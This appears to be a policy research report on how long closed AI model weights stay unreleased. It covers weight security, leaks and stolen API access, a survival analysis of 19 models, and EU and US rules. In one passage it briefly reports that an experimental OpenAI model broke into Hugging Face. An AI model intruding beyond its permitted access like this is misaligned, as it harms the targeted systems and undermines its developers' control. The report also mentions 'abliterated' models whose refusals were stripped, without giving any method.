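Some security commitments are too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer that promised to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations once its models showed certain dangerous abilities. The developer said the measures would make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states. The assessment gave it 0% for measurable security thresholds because it had set no figures that an auditor could test. Waiting for signs of danger is also risky, since some protections take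 years to build and an attacker could copy the weights before they are finished.

RAND is more optimistic about defending against ordinary attackers than against states. In a 2026 report, it suggested that most leading developers might already have the protections required at its lower security levels. But in 2024 it concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and later work gives little reason to think this has changed. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. It recommends special hardware to guard the weights, which RAND had urged the industry to develop in 2024. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) sets out requirements for reaching that level, but no leading company has shown publicly that it meets them.

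No leading closed model's weights have become public. Part of the reason may be that hobbyists, activists and criminals are the attackers most likely to publish stolen weights, and SL3 security should stop most of them. States are the most likely to defeat SL3, but they have the least reason to publish. The absence of public leaks is therefore reasonable evidence of adequate protection against ordinary attackers, but almost no evidence of protection against states.

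### Stolen access, leaked documents and imitation

News reports often say a model has "leaked" after other security failures, even when its weights stay private. In April 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model could find software vulnerabilities. Bloomberg then reported that an unauthorised group was using it. According to Fortune's summary of that report (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined this person's access with information about Anthropic's practices from an earlier leak to guess where the model was available online. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' systems.

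There is no evidence that the group obtained the weights. It could send requests to the model, but the model's safeguards remained in place and Anthropic could still shut off the group's access. The incident still shows a weakness in relying on a provider to control who uses a closed model. Bloomberg reported that the group had used Mythos continuously since its release and still had access when the story appeared. The group apparently did not use it for cyberattacks, but a more hostile one could have done serious damage in that time.

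Criminals also steal access to models that are on general sale. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a service called Jet Night that sold unlimited access to leading models for about \$60 a month, apparently using keys stolen from other companies. One supplier of stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly \$1 million. Jet Night had several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. If the criminals had stolen the weights instead, they would have had to pay for processors to run the models, but nobody could have cut off their access.

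Leaked documents reveal even less of the model itself. In March 2026, a faulty setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, as The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports. They included drafts of the Mythos announcement, in which Anthropic called the model the most powerful it had ever developed, according to Fortune (2026). Readers learned about the model's abilities, its cost and Anthropic's release plans, but could not run it.

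Source code and technical knowledge can be more valuable than weights, because they may help a competitor train its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) argues that this knowledge is also harder to guard. It is spread across code, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. But the recipient still has to pay for data and computing, whereas someone who steals weights gets a model that is already trained.

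A competitor can also imitate a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Stanford did this with Alpaca. Distillation leaves the original model closed, but RAND includes it among the ways to steal weights because a good imitation can provide much of the original's value.

### Retired models

A company may keep a model's weights after withdrawing it from service. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will keep GPT-4's weights too. These plans benefit researchers who may want to study old models, but they also require the companies to guard the files indefinitely.

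A retired model is easier to protect than one in service. The company can keep the weights on a few encrypted offline drives, because no customers are using the model. It can also delete the copies in its data centres, although it has to find all of them, including any that employees or partners made. The greater risk may be neglect, since a company earns nothing from a retired model and may stop checking who can reach its old backups.

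Losing an old model also does less damage as open models improve. Someone who stole the original GPT-4 today would get a less capable model than several that are free to download. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-20b, scores 137. Newer models lose their advantage quickly too. GPT-5.3 Codex set a record of 156 in February 2026, and Kimi K3, whose weights came out that July, scores 157.

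The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people can study a model whose weights they have to find flaws in similar closed models. Retired weights could also help an attacker find prompts that defeat the safeguards of a company's current model, if that model was built on the older one or shares much of its training. Publishing a retired model carries the same risk, so the company needs to consider both how capable the model is and how closely it resembles those still in service.

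## How long the closed periods lasted

Closed periods have ranged from a few days to more than six years. The table below covers 19 models, eight of them still closed on 4 December 2026. For the other eleven, it counts the days until anyone could download the served version or a closely related one, such as a base checkpoint. The last column shows which version became available.

| Model | First access | Start | Weights public | Days closed | Cause | Served version? |
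|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's first image model | Paid service | 3 October 2022 | By about 8 October 2022 | About 5 | Leak after a break-in | Probably |
| LLaMA | Gated weights | 24 February 2023 | 3 March 2023 | 7 | Leak by a recipient | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | API and apps | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 | Planned release | Probably |
| Stable Diffusion | Hosted service | August 2022 | August 2022 | 12 | Leak before a planned release | Unclear |
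| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's own service | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 | Planned release | Probably |
| Mistral Large 4 | API preview | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 | Planned release | No, a further-trained version |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta's own services | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 71 | Release promised after launch | No, a version with extra safety training |
| miqu | Gated weights for customers | Uncertain, probably after 27 September 2023 | About 28 January 2024 | At most about 123 | Leak by a customer's employee | Probably |
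| Grok-1 | Chatbot for selected subscribers | Early November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | About 134 | Later release | No, the base checkpoint |
| GPT-2, full version | Withheld, except from partners | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 | Staged release | Yes |
| Grok 2 | Chatbot | August 2024 | 23 August 2025 | About 375 | Later release | Tuned, but the version is unclear |
| Muse Wonder | API | 12 October 2026 | Still closed | 53 so far | | |
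| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's own service | June 2026 | Still closed | About 180 so far | | |
| Muse Spark, April version | Meta AI app and website | 8 April 2026 | Still closed | 240 so far | | |
| Grok 3 | Chatbot for subscribers | February 2025 | Still closed, though promised | About 655 so far | | |
| AlphaFold 3 | Website | 8 May 2024 | Approved academics only, after 187 days | 940 so far | | |
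| Mistral Medium, first version | API | December 2023 | Still closed, unless miqu was a copy | About 1,090 so far | | |
| GPT-4 | App and API | March 2023 | Still closed | About 1,360 so far | | |
| GPT-3 | API | June 2020 | Still closed | About 2,370 so far | | |

Some of these dates are less certain than others. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* also dates the LLaMA torrent to 3 March, but Tech Newsday put it a day earlier. The miqu figure is an upper limit, and NovelAI's could be as high as 58 days. Muse Spark has two rows because Meta apparently built the open model from version 1.2 and has not published the April version.

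### Why the average of the finished cases misleads

The eleven closed periods that have ended lasted 94 days on average, and six of them lasted 23 days or less. This average leaves out every model that has stayed closed, so it is not evidence that closed models usually become public within a few months.

Statisticians call this problem right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in that group only if they died within days, so the group makes the disease seem to kill faster than it did. Similarly, Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale 42 days before 4 December, so it could be among the finished cases only if its closed period lasted no more than 42 days.

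Finished cases also can't show how many models never become public. If the models that come out do so after 94 days on average, someone who studied only those models would calculate the same average whether 90 of 100 closed models eventually came out or only 10. Seaman and colleagues show that no statistical correction can recover the missing share from such data without an added assumption or outside information.

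### A survival calculation

The usual solution is to include the models that are still closed, but only for as long as anyone has observed them. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier described a way to do this in 1958, and medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, set out the formula:

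S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over every day up to t on which an event happened

Here S(t) is the estimated share of models still closed after t days, d is the number of models that became public on a given day of their closed period, and n is the number still closed and under observation just before that day.

All 19 models were closed until day 5, when NovelAI's weights came out, leaving 18/19, or 95%, closed. LLaMA leaked on day 7, leaving 17 of those 18 closed, so the share fell to 18/19 × 17/18, or 89%. On day 23 the count of closed models fell from 14 to 13. Muse Wonder leaves the count at 53 days because its status after that is not yet known, so the next calculation, for Muse Spark 1.2 on day 71, uses 12 models.

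| Day | Closed and observed just before | Became public | Estimated share still closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 18 | 1 | 89% |
| 11 | 17 | 1 | 84% |
| 12 | 16 | 2 | 74% |
| 23 | 14 | 1 | 68% |
| 71 | 12 | 1 | 63% |
| 123 | 11 | 1 | 57% |
| 134 | 10 | 1 | 51% |
| 264 | 7 | 1 | 44% |
| 375 | 6 | 1 | 37% |

The median closed period is 264 days, the first day on which the estimated share of models still closed is half or less. This is more than eleven times the median for models whose closed periods have ended. An estimated 44% of models would still be closed after one year. The share stays at 37% after day 375 because none of the five older models has leaked or been openly released.

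The estimate that 44% of models remain closed after one year is not a forecast for the next closed model, because these 19 models are not a random sample. Most of the models whose closed periods ended were included because those periods ended in an interesting way, while only a few of the many models that stayed closed were included. Adding six more closed models (Claude 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5) raises the one-year estimate to 58%. The share still closed then never falls to half, so there is no median to report. Even if the original 19 were a random sample, the usual formula for sampling error would give a range of about 20% to 68%.

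The definition of the closed period matters about as much. Under a strict definition, the served versions of Grok-1 and Muse Spark 1.2 and the preview of Mistral Large 4 are still closed, because the public got different weights. Counting those three closed periods as ongoing raises the one-year estimate to 59%. The lower figure is more useful for judging misuse, and the higher one is more useful for research that needs the exact served weights.

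D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method, and these cases fit none of them well. One is that the dates are exact. The dates for miqu and NovelAI are not, but this has little effect on the results. If miqu leaked after 30 days instead of 123, the one-year estimate would change by less than one percentage point.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes early and late cases have the same prospects. In this group, all planned releases of large language models within a month of launch date from 2026, so GPT-3's history may be a poor guide to a model launched today. The method also assumes that models which drop out of the count early are as likely to become public as those that remain. Muse Wonder dropped out only because it is new, but its weights may be less likely to become public than those of an average model in the table, because Meta generally keeps its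 most advanced models closed.

### What ended the closed periods

Leaks ended four of the eleven closed periods that have finished, three of them within 12 days. LLaMA and miqu fit the idea that weights leak once outsiders hold full copies. GPT-2, which does not seem to have leaked, also fits because OpenAI had only four partners. NovelAI does not fit, because its subscribers never received the weights and someone got them by breaking into the company's systems.

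AlphaFold 3 is also a poor fit, because no leak appears to have made its weights public, even though Google began giving them to approved academics more than two years ago. Scientists may have little reason to pass them on, because similar models were already free to download when Google opened applications. The chance of a leak depends on how much other people want the model as well as on how many recipients have it.

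What a developer gains from a model also affects how long it stays closed. A company that sells access may lose customers by publishing a model, while one that wants others to build on its work gains users. WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) reports that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said he wants to win users through openness and wider availability than American competitors offer. xAI charged for access to Grok 3, which is still closed. Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals* describes the model as part of a \$22-a-month subscription to X.

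Muse Spark doesn't fit this explanation well, because Meta kept the weights closed for the first three months even though it had no general API to sell. Developers also don't have to choose entirely between selling access and gaining adoption, because a licence can preserve some of the income after the weights are released. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that people may use and further train the model commercially, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. Moonshot has a similar rule for large hosting companies. Both developers can therefore charge the businesses most likely to undercut their own APIs.

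A company gives up less by releasing an older or weaker model once it has a stronger closed one. Meta launched Muse Wonder three days before it published Muse Spark Open, and xAI had already replaced Grok 2 twice when it released that model's weights. Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy launched in July 2025, the month before the Grok 2 release, according to Open Source For You's *Elon Musk And xAI Open Source Grok 2.5*.

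But developers don't always wait for a stronger model before opening one. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 while it was the company's newest model, and Mistral opened Mistral Large 4 while it was the company's largest. Having a successor doesn't guarantee release either, since GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 3 all have successors and are still closed.

Outside replication helped lead OpenAI to release GPT-2 openly, as the company acknowledged. It may also have made it easier for Google to share AlphaFold 3, although DeepMind had promised the weights before its competitors' versions appeared. GPT-3 is the clearest counterexample, because OpenAI still hasn't released its weights even though the LLaMA leak gave everyone a smaller model that did better on most benchmarks. A good substitute doesn't give a developer a reason to do the work of publishing its own model.

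Developers can also reproduce some of a closed model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that White House officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, and that Moonshot had not publicly responded. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3's release made some of Fable's abilities downloadable while Fable itself stayed closed.

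Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises to release models. Moonshot and Mistral kept theirs almost to the day, Meta was slower than it had suggested, and xAI is more than nine months past its date for Grok 3. Public pressure worked on DeepMind, which responded within days to the scientists' protest by promising academics the AlphaFold 3 weights. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, despite the campaign by the model's users.

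A developer's general support for openness is an even weaker sign that it will publish a particular model. Digital Trends reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Google joined about 50 companies in backing a letter that urged the US government not to impose heavy restrictions on open-weight models. Both still keep their leading models closed. A company can want open models to be legal, and even publish some, without wanting to give away the ones it sells.

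The cases are too few, and the causes overlap too much, to measure the effect of each cause separately. For example, Kimi K3's developer wanted adoption and had promised a release date, but it probably made the promise because it wanted adoption. The clearest difference is whether the developer had decided to publish the weights before anyone outside used the model. That was true of Stable Diffusion, the two Kimi models and Mistral Large 4, and all four became public within 23 days. For the other 15 models, the survival calculation puts the share still closed after a year at 56%. This difference is partly to be expected, because companies that plan to publish soon usually do.

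### How far behind the leaders the models were

A model's lag behind the leading models when its weights come out depends on how far behind it was at launch and how much those models improved while it was closed. A model that launches six months behind and stays closed for a year without updates will be about 18 months behind when its weights come out. Months are a rough measure of lag, because progress is uneven and a model may be strong in one subject and weak in another.

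| Model | Position when the weights became public |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Salesforce had released a slightly larger model, and a group at Brown University one of the same size |
| NovelAI's first image model | Days old, and unusually good at anime pictures |
| LLaMA | By Meta's account, level with leading models from about a year earlier |
| miqu | Second only to GPT-4, then 10 months old, on one benchmark |
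| Grok-1 | No clear advantage over the open model Mixtral, and probably at least a year behind GPT-4 |
| AlphaFold 3 (gated release) | Two similar models were already available |
| Grok 2 | A year old, and behind the best open models |
| Kimi K3 | About five months behind on Epoch AI's index |
| Muse Spark Open | Behind Kimi K3 on a programming test but ahead on a test of using software tools |
| Mistral Large 4 | 41% on a programming test on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% |
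| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7% on the same test, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 |

Stable Diffusion is missing because comparing image generators from 2022 depends heavily on taste and on the kind of picture.

The estimate for LLaMA comes from the *LLaMA* paper, which called the largest version competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, models that DeepMind and Google had described in spring 2022. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked. OpenAI launched GPT-4 later in March 2023, within days of the leak, which put LLaMA further behind.

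Several of the 2026 comparisons rely on tests the developers ran themselves. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open rivals Chinese open models and sometimes beats them. Arab 48 cautions that the model's results vary by task and test settings, which makes a single ranking unreliable. Mistral claims the highest score of any Western open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but news.at adds that Mistral's own model page shows Chinese open models ahead.

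A short closed period therefore doesn't guarantee that the public gets a leading model. Mistral Large 4 was closed for only 23 days and was still well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at programming. The length of the closed period matters more for a model that is near the front when first deployed. xAI's Grok 2 was closed for a year, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 was closed for only 11 days.

Kimi K3's position also depends on the ability being measured. The five-month lag in the table comes from comparing its overall score with GPT-5.3 Codex's record from February 2026. Moonshot's own tests put it close to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Decoder reports that an independent British test found its cyber abilities far behind those of the leading models, and that its mathematics was also much weaker. Its public release was therefore less of an advance in cyber abilities than its overall scores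 suggested.

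## What this means for rules that treat closed models as lower risk

A rule that gives every closed model lighter duties would have treated GPT-4 and Kimi K3 alike at launch, when both were closed. GPT-4 is still closed after more than three and a half years, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days, on a date it had announced at launch.

### The case for lighter duties

Suppose two models are equally capable, but one is available only through an API and anyone can download the other. Under the proposal, the developer of the API model would have lighter duties because it can still watch for misuse, correct faults and end the service after launch, whereas the other developer has to get everything right before publication. The API developer might run fewer safety tests, report less often, or launch at a higher level of measured risk.

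Many downloadable copies of AI models no longer have their safeguards. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means altered to stop refusing requests.

A government can also force a company to withdraw a hosted model. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to remove public access to them (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress questioned the legal basis for the controls, which the government lifted at the end of the month. A similar order against Kimi K3 after 27 July might have stopped American companies from hosting it, but would not have affected the copies people were running in other countries.

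Closed weights mainly protect against misuse by outsiders. An experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July even though nobody outside OpenAI had its weights. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites the incident as evidence that risks don't divide neatly between open and closed models. The incident is a good reason not to relax the rules on a developer's own testing, but it doesn't weaken the case for giving some credit to a developer that monitors its customers.

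### The objection from duration

A regulator who classifies a model at launch may be relying on safeguards that will soon disappear. If Moonshot had tested Kimi K3 less thoroughly because it was on an API, the weights might have come out before anyone ran more thorough tests, and Moonshot could not have taken the weights back.

Offering a model only through an API reduces harm for as long as the weights stay closed, but the benefit may be small. Suppose a model is worth misusing for 18 months after launch. Grok 2 was closed for 68% of that time, Muse Spark 1.2 for 13%, Kimi K3 for 2% and LLaMA for about 1%. An attacker could have waited for Kimi K3's weights, since the release date was public.

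They can also point out that the most capable models have stayed closed. None of the 23 record-setting models on Epoch AI's index has become public. But a rule based on release mode would also treat Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 as lower risk, even though their developers had already promised to publish them. The record of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supports treating models as lower risk when their developers guard the weights and have no plan to release them. That treatment still needs review, because companies can change their policies, as Meta did twice in 2026.

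A model opened late may add little to what people can already download, as was the case with Grok 2 and the full GPT-2. But seven of the eleven closed periods that have ended lasted 71 days or less, which is rarely long enough for open models to catch up. LLaMA was unusually good for its size when it leaked. A model that is behind overall can also be ahead in one dangerous skill, so a regulator would need to compare specific abilities as well as total scores.

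These replies justify treating closed models as somewhat lower risk. How much lower depends on the developer's plans, its security and the strength of existing open models. A regulator can ask about all of these at launch.

### What EU law requires when weights become public

The EU's AI Act does not generally favour closed models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text from July 2026, developers of open-source models are exempt from two documentation duties that developers of closed models must meet. The developer of an ordinary closed model could therefore become exempt by publishing it under an open-source licence.

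The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists the extra duties for developers of these models, whether open or closed. Developers must evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattacks.

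The EU AI Act's main checks apply when a developer places a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the developer first makes the model available in the EU, whether through an API, a download or another route. Publishing the same weights later does not count as placing the model on the market again, so the Act does not clearly require the developer to repeat its launch tests. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks continues after launch.

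The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to meet these duties, deals with later publication more directly. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists withholding the weights "initially" as an example of a safety measure, so developers already get some credit for closed release. A developer that signs the Code must explain to EU officials why a model's risks are acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold. If the explanation relies on API filters, publishing the weights undermines it, and the developer must reassess the model and update its report.

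The deadline for the new assessment is less clear. The developer must finish it before releasing a "deliberate change to a model", but in other cases only within a reasonable time. Mistral trained Large 4 further before publishing it, so the stricter deadline would apply. A developer that publishes exactly the weights it has been serving could argue that it changed only who has access. Applying the stricter deadline there too seems better, because under the Code a model with different safeguards counts as a different version, and signatories must interpret the rules in light of their purpose.

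Signatories must also protect a model's weights until anyone can download them or the developer has securely deleted them. Their defences must address insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If someone steals the weights, the developer must report the theft within five days of finding out, even if nobody has been hurt. This reporting rule would cover a break-in like NovelAI's if it happened to a systemic-risk model. It less clearly covers a leak by an approved recipient, who takes nothing from the developer's own storage.

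The Code's security rules do not apply to a closed model that is less capable than an open one. This spares companies the expense of guarding obsolete files, but each strong open release can also end the requirement to protect other companies' closed models. Going by Epoch AI's index alone, OpenAI could argue that Kimi K3's release ended its duty to secure GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores one point lower. The overall score would be a poor basis for that decision, because Kimi K3's cyber abilities lag behind it.

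The Code's rules don't bind every developer. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land, so it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, but they have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

People who alter published weights rarely take on duties by doing so. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a provider's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

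### California, New York and the US export rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU figure. According to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, so it includes both API access and downloads. If a developer publishes the weights of a model it has already been serving, the model is neither new nor modified, and the law doesn't clearly require another report.

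SB 53 also requires developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue to publish a policy on catastrophic risks and follow it. The policy must describe how they review risks before deciding to deploy a model. A developer could use it to commit to new tests before opening any weights, but the law doesn't specify those tests.

SB 53 is weaker on leaks. Stolen weights count as a reportable incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments narrowed some types of incident to those that cause harm. If someone put a closed model on a torrent, its developer would have no duty under this provision to tell the state until somebody was hurt. The developer would then normally have 15 days to report, and by that time the state would have lost its chance to warn likely targets.

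New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 treated the theft or accidental release of model weights as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even before anyone was injured. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, described the bill as similar to SB 53 while it awaited the governor's signature. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53, so the final definition of an incident is probably narrower. The law probably doesn't require new tests just because a developer releases the weights of a model it already offers.

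The US Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export rule from January 2025, was stricter on closed models than on open ones. Companies needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. Published weights were exempt, so opening a model would have ended the licence requirement. The rule aimed to keep valuable weights from rival countries, which a government can't do once anyone can download them.

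Companies never had to follow the licence rules. Two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. In December 2025, the Greek news site Liberal.gr still described the repeal as a pledge by President Trump.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Duty after a leak | Duty when a developer opens unchanged weights |
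|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with its Code, for systemic-risk models | In force, but the Code is voluntary | Signatories report a theft within five days | Signatories reassess the model if their earlier reasoning relied on closed weights |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Report only if the theft causes death or injury | No clear new duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably close to California's | Probably none |
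| US export rule | Withdrawn before companies had to comply | None | None; publication would have ended the licence requirement |

### American moves against open weights in 2026

No general federal ban on open weights appears to have been in force by early December 2026. The most restrictive proposals targeted Chinese models. In July, the Trump administration debated barring American companies from using them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Start-ups objected to such restrictions. Nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council.

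In November, two Republican House committee chairs proposed a narrower ban that would cover federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems.

These proposals depend on a model's country of origin, so they would not cover Meta's Muse Spark Open. They would also restrict who may use the weights without making the weights any less public. Applying them could be difficult, because Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its main closed model on one from Moonshot. If a closed product starts from public weights, as this one does, any credit it gets for being closed should cover only what the company added.

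Other federal proposals focus on testing before launch. The voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June take place before developers give a model to "trusted partners", which may be months before anyone publishes the weights. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would create a framework for testing models before deployment. A draft House bill would require audits twice a year but also override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what they will do about AI.

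### Four possible remedies

A regulator could keep lighter duties for closed models but add conditions. LLaMA, Grok-1 and Mistral Large 4 are useful tests of those conditions because their weights came out in different ways. A recipient leaked LLaMA, xAI decided to open Grok-1 after launch, and Mistral had promised the weights of Large 4 from the first day.

The comparison assumes a rule that covers all three models, and current laws might not. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10^23 calculations, or one-eighteenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Grok-1 uses 79 billion weights per token, so it would have needed about 21 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, roughly ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 2 in the same year.

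| Remedy | LLaMA | Grok-1 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and fresh tests before publication | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Security standard for lighter duties | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Lighter duties expire after six months | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Classification by the widest planned release | Caught only if gated copies count as open | Missed, unless xAI already planned to publish | Caught on the first day |

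**Notice and fresh tests.** A developer would have to warn the regulator before publishing weights and test the exact files it intended to release. A 30-day notice period starting with Musk's announcement would have delayed the Grok-1 release by 24 days, from 17 March to 10 April 2024. The tests would have covered the base checkpoint and probably found little of concern, because its abilities were ordinary. The delay and an expensive evaluation would therefore have brought only a small gain in safety.

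Fresh tests would have been more useful for Mistral Large 4, which improved considerably at programming during its preview. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk. Mistral finished training around 27 October 2026, so 20 business days of tests on the final version would have ended around 24 November, 26 days after the release. Advance notice would not have helped with LLaMA, because the model was leaked and leakers don't notify regulators.

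Under a security standard, lighter duties would apply only if the developer could show that its defences were strong enough for the model. Meta's LLaMA would not have qualified, even before it leaked. The EU Code, for example, calls for a register of every device that stores the weights and alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. Meta could not have met those conditions while letting researchers download the weights to their own computers. It would have had to accept the heavier duties or keep the weights on its own machines, which would have cut some of researchers' freedom to examine and alter the models.

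Security can't stop a developer from choosing to publish its own weights, as xAI and Mistral did. Both companies would have paid for strong protection that soon became unnecessary. The cost is easier to justify for a company such as Anthropic, which keeps its models closed for years.

An **expiry date** would end the developer's lighter duties after a fixed time unless the developer renewed them. A six-month limit would have come too late for all three models. Only two of the eleven closed periods that have ended, those of GPT-2 and Grok 2, lasted longer than six months. OpenAI would also have had to renew GPT-4's status seven times by December 2026, even though the model's weights had stayed closed throughout.

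A shorter limit would catch more models but create more paperwork. Expiry works better for a model like Grok 3. Its first renewal would have been due in August 2025, when Musk promised to publish the weights, and the regulator could have reclassified it then.

Rules could classify a model by the widest release its developer plans, so that a developer intending to publish the weights would have the duties of an open model from the start. The AI Act leaves room for this, since Recital 111 allows the thresholds for systemic risk to reflect how a model will reach the market. Under such a rule, Mistral would have had to complete the heavier tests before its preview on 6 October. That would have delayed the feedback it wanted from early users, and it would have had to repeat some of the tests after further training. A better version would require a test plan before the preview and the full results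 before the weights are published.

This remedy would have missed Grok-1 if xAI had not yet decided by November 2023 to open it. For LLaMA, the result depends on how the rule treats gated weights. A regulator could treat gated weights as open once more than a set number of recipients had them, while still allowing a small group of testers like the four partners that had early access to GPT-2.

Classifying models by their developers' release plans also gives developers a reason to hide those plans. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model and, five days later, promised to publish it. Rules could impose a waiting period on any developer that declares a model closed and then changes its mind. A three-month wait starting from Meta's promise would have moved the release from 15 October to 10 November. A penalty for false declarations would also help. SB 53 already bans materially misleading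 statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

For Grok-1 and Mistral Large 4, requiring notice and fresh tests offers the most protection for the burden it imposes. A regulator also needs a security standard, since it is the only one of the four measures that addresses leaks directly. Asking about release plans at launch takes little effort and gives testers more time. An expiry date adds the least, provided that lighter duties end automatically when the weights become public.

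The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving developers a reason to announce their release plans. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against the theft and imitation of their models. In return for that protection, the institute would have them release capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. Testers would then know when to expect a release, but the schedule would also pressure them to approve it.
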